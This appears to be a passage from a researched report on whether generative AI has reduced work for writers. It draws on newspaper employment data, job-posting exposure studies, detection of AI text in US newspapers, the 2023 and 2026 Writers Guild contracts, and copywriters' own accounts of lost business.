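Job losses did not speed up. If newspapers had kept shrinking at their earlier rate, they would have had about 82,800 jobs in 2025, only 600 more than they did. Publishing as a whole had about 4,400 more jobs than if its earlier trend had continued.

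Politano reports that publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs, compared with 40,200 in this table. His period runs to the summer of 2026, and he may include publishers that the older categories leave out. He also finds that losses across the creative industries sped up in recent months, too late to appear in this table's annual figures, which end in 2025.

A steady decline in newspaper employment does not rule out an effect on writers, because most newspaper employees are neither reporters nor editors. According to the Bureau's occupational profiles, newspapers employed about 13,800 reporters in 2024, roughly 15% of their staff, and a similar number of editors. The rest do jobs such as selling advertising, running presses and delivering papers. If AI had eliminated a tenth of the reporters' jobs, total newspaper employment would have been only about 1.5% lower, a difference too small to notice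 in a series that fell by 17% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

Even a newsroom that publishes no AI-written articles can lose jobs if AI search summaries reduce visits to its site and therefore its advertising income. Employment figures cannot separate these job losses from those caused by the older shift of advertising to Google and Facebook.

### Exposed occupations and younger workers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs between them, as exposed to AI. Employment in those occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The largest losses were among customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople, so the gap is not evidence about writers in particular.

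Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger relative losses in payroll records, and they suspect that AI has contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reaches a different conclusion in *Class of 2026*. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A common cause, such as a weaker economy, would explain this more simply than AI would. Still, unemployment may have risen for different reasons in the two groups. The institute also reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, but this does not rule out serious losses among the other 15%.

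Employers can also change a job instead of eliminating it. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model scored each posting's AI exposure much as Siddiq and Zhang scored freelance fields, by the share of tasks that AI could greatly speed up. The researchers then split the change in average exposure into three parts:

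change in average exposure = Σ Δ*w* × *e* + Σ *w* × Δ*e* + Σ Δ*w* × Δ*e*

Here *w* is a type of job's share of all postings, *e* is its exposure at the start, and Δ marks a change. The first sum measures shifts in hiring between types of job, the second measures changes in the tasks within each type, and the third is the interaction between the two.

Suppose half of a publisher's vacancies are for writers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for event staff, with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.5. A year later, writers make up 40% of the vacancies, and their exposure has fallen to 0.7 because the publisher now wants them to do more interviews. The average has dropped to 0.4. The shift in hiring, which leaves fewer vacancies for writers, contributed −0.06. The change in tasks, which alters the work writers do, contributed −0.05, and the interaction between the two contributed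 +0.01.

In the real data, average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. Since the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring have accounted for 52% of the fall and changes in tasks for 39%. Among senior jobs, shifts in hiring accounted for 71%. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so beginners may find fewer of the usual openings and unfamiliar duties in those that remain. A young journalist, for example, might have to check AI drafts before learning to write a news story.

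The method does not show that AI caused the change. Exposure to AI is highest in finance, professional services and information, and a hiring slump in those industries for any other reason would also lower the average. Seniority is only a rough guide to age. The case that AI has hurt young workers in exposed occupations is stronger than the case that it has sped up job losses in publishing, but economists still dispute it, and none of these results covers young writers separately.

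### AI-written articles in American newspapers

Newspapers use much less AI text than the web as a whole. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram classified about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. Graphite found that about half of new web articles at that time were written mainly by AI, a stricter criterion than the newspaper study used.

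Pangram probably flagged some of the 9% by mistake. Graphite measured an average error rate of 1.7% on web articles. If Pangram wrongly flagged human-written newspaper articles at that rate, about one in six of its flags would be false, and more than 7% of articles would still contain AI text.

The flagged articles were more common in small local newspapers, in certain ownership groups, and on subjects such as weather and technology. Because the survey covers articles from a single summer, it cannot show whether local newspapers dismissed reporters because they had AI or turned to AI because they had lost their reporters years earlier.

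Russell and colleagues also checked 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles from the same newspapers. Many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. A senator who uses a chatbot for an opinion piece may take work from a speechwriter, but not from a staff reporter.

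The researchers examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI. Articles flagged as AI were also 8.2 times as likely as those classified as human to contain invented claims. AI may be the cause, but newspapers that use it heavily may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

These errors limit how many jobs a newsroom can cut by using AI. If ten reporters each work 40 hours a week and spend a quarter of that time writing up their findings, halving the writing time saves 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. If someone then needs 20 hours to check the drafts, the saving is less than one job. The editor can dismiss a reporter or send the same ten people out to find more stories, and a newspaper that is losing advertisers will be tempted to dismiss one.

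The savings are larger at a newspaper that mostly rewrites press releases and agency reports. If writing up takes 80% of the time, halving it saves 160 hours, or four jobs out of ten, before subtracting time for checking. The reporters most at risk are therefore those whose employers had already stopped sending them out to report.

### Screenwriters and their contracts

Unlike other writers, American screenwriters have a union contract that limits what employers may do with AI. The Writers Guild won it in 2023 after a 148-day strike, along with minimum staff numbers for the rooms where writers develop a series, according to Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*. The contract does not ban AI, although the entertainment site Showbiz411 headed its copy of the terms *A.I. Banned*.

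| Situation | Rule since 2023 |
|---|---|
| A studio wants to treat AI as the writer of a script | Forbidden, since only a person can be a writer under the contract |
| A studio gives a writer AI-generated material to work from | Allowed if the studio discloses it, but the material cannot reduce the writer's credit |
| A writer wants to use AI | Allowed if the company agrees |
| A company wants to force a writer to use AI | Forbidden |

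These rules give studios much less reason to generate a draft with AI and hire a writer to polish it, but they do not require studios to order any scripts.

The Guild's members approved a new four-year contract in April 2026, with 90% in favour (*WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP*). It keeps the 2023 protections and adds one on AI training. A company that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial AI system must now notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. The summary mentions no right to refuse a licence and no fixed fee. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the contract "fairly light" on AI.

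Health insurance mattered more in these negotiations, partly because so many writers had lost work. The Guild says the industry had shrunk, leaving fewer jobs and more writers relying on credits from earlier work to stay insured. To keep the fund solvent, it accepted an increase in the annual earnings writers need to qualify, from about $47,000 now to $53,773 from July 2027. Someone who sells one television script and little else may therefore lose their insurance as well as part of their income.

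Writers lost a lot of work despite the protections. The strike may explain part of the drop of 1,319 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, but Politano's figures show that film and television employment was still falling in 2026 and came close to a 30-year low that summer.

AI scripts cannot account for most of those losses. The industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, and only 4,738 Guild members voted on the 2026 contract. Even if every one of those voters had lost a job, some 95,000 other people would have too, including camera operators, set builders and drivers. The Guild also describes the problem as studios making fewer films and series, which would put all of these people out of work at once.

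AI may still have played a part that the contract does not cover. Politano reports that films and series are losing viewing time to videos by amateurs, who increasingly use AI to help make them or to generate them outright. If people watch these videos instead of dramas, studios earn less and order fewer scripts. This doesn't breach their contract with the Guild, which cannot control what people watch. Writers who use AI with the company's consent may also finish drafts faster and need fewer paid weeks.

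### What writers report

Statistics miss many self-employed writers. Their own accounts fill part of this gap and are good evidence of how people lose work, but not of how many do.

A University of Cambridge survey found that more than half of published British novelists thought AI might eventually replace their work entirely, according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews. The novelist Haruki Murakami disagrees and believes that good writing comes from flashes of inspiration that AI cannot have. These are opinions, not measurements of lost sales. Novelists know their trade, but they have no special knowledge of what future models will be able to do or what readers will buy.

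Copywriters report that they have already lost business to AI. *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (Chan, 2025) summarises accounts that the technology journalist Brian Merchant collected for his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*. Marcus Wiesner's agency, which wrote website copy for start-ups and small businesses, once had eight employees and annual revenue of $600,000, but it made less than $10,000 in 2025. His clients decided that ChatGPT's work was good enough, which fits the steep fall in demand for routine copy on freelance marketplaces.

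Another contributor wrote social-media posts for small businesses as a freelancer for a company. Her work shrank month by month and then stopped. The company had moved its clients to templates that generated the posts with AI, kept a few employees to manage the process, and let the freelancers go without telling them. She thought the posts got worse and that nobody minded.

Jacques Reulet II first contacted Merchant in May 2025, when his job had become teaching AI to do the work he had once trained people to do. His employer dismissed him six months later. A communications worker at a non-profit still has his job, and employment statistics would count him as fully employed, but he spends three or four hours a day playing solitaire because AI has taken over so much of his work.

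Some of the losses in these accounts were more complicated than AI replacing a writer. Brian Penny had ghostwritten articles for executives for more than ten years. His clients began answering his interview questions with ChatGPT, so he no longer got the personal knowledge that had made the articles worth publishing. His writing income fell from $40,000–$50,000 a year to $12,000, but he had also come to hate the work, and by the end of 2023 he could not go on with it. He now earns $30,000 a year selling AI-generated images.

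Merchant asked for stories from people whose work AI had affected, so writers who are doing well had little reason to reply. His contributors also cannot always know why clients stopped hiring them. A small business may cancel its copywriting to save money but mention AI because that sounds better than being short of cash.

The author Geoff Bagwell, who had published more than 300 short stories in British women's magazines over 15 years, received a more explicit explanation. In July 2026 he wrote in *The Spectator* (*AI has taken my job*) that one magazine had dropped him by email, explaining that its in-house team would be "using AI tools to compile future editions". Bagwell took this to mean that AI would write the stories, which is likely, although "compile" could also mean choosing and arranging them.

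Bagwell had expected this. A few months earlier, he had asked ChatGPT for a funny 700-word love story with a surprising and satisfying ending. He never submitted the result, though he thought it was as good as anything he had written or read. Many critics would judge the story more harshly, but they were not the readers the magazine was buying stories for.
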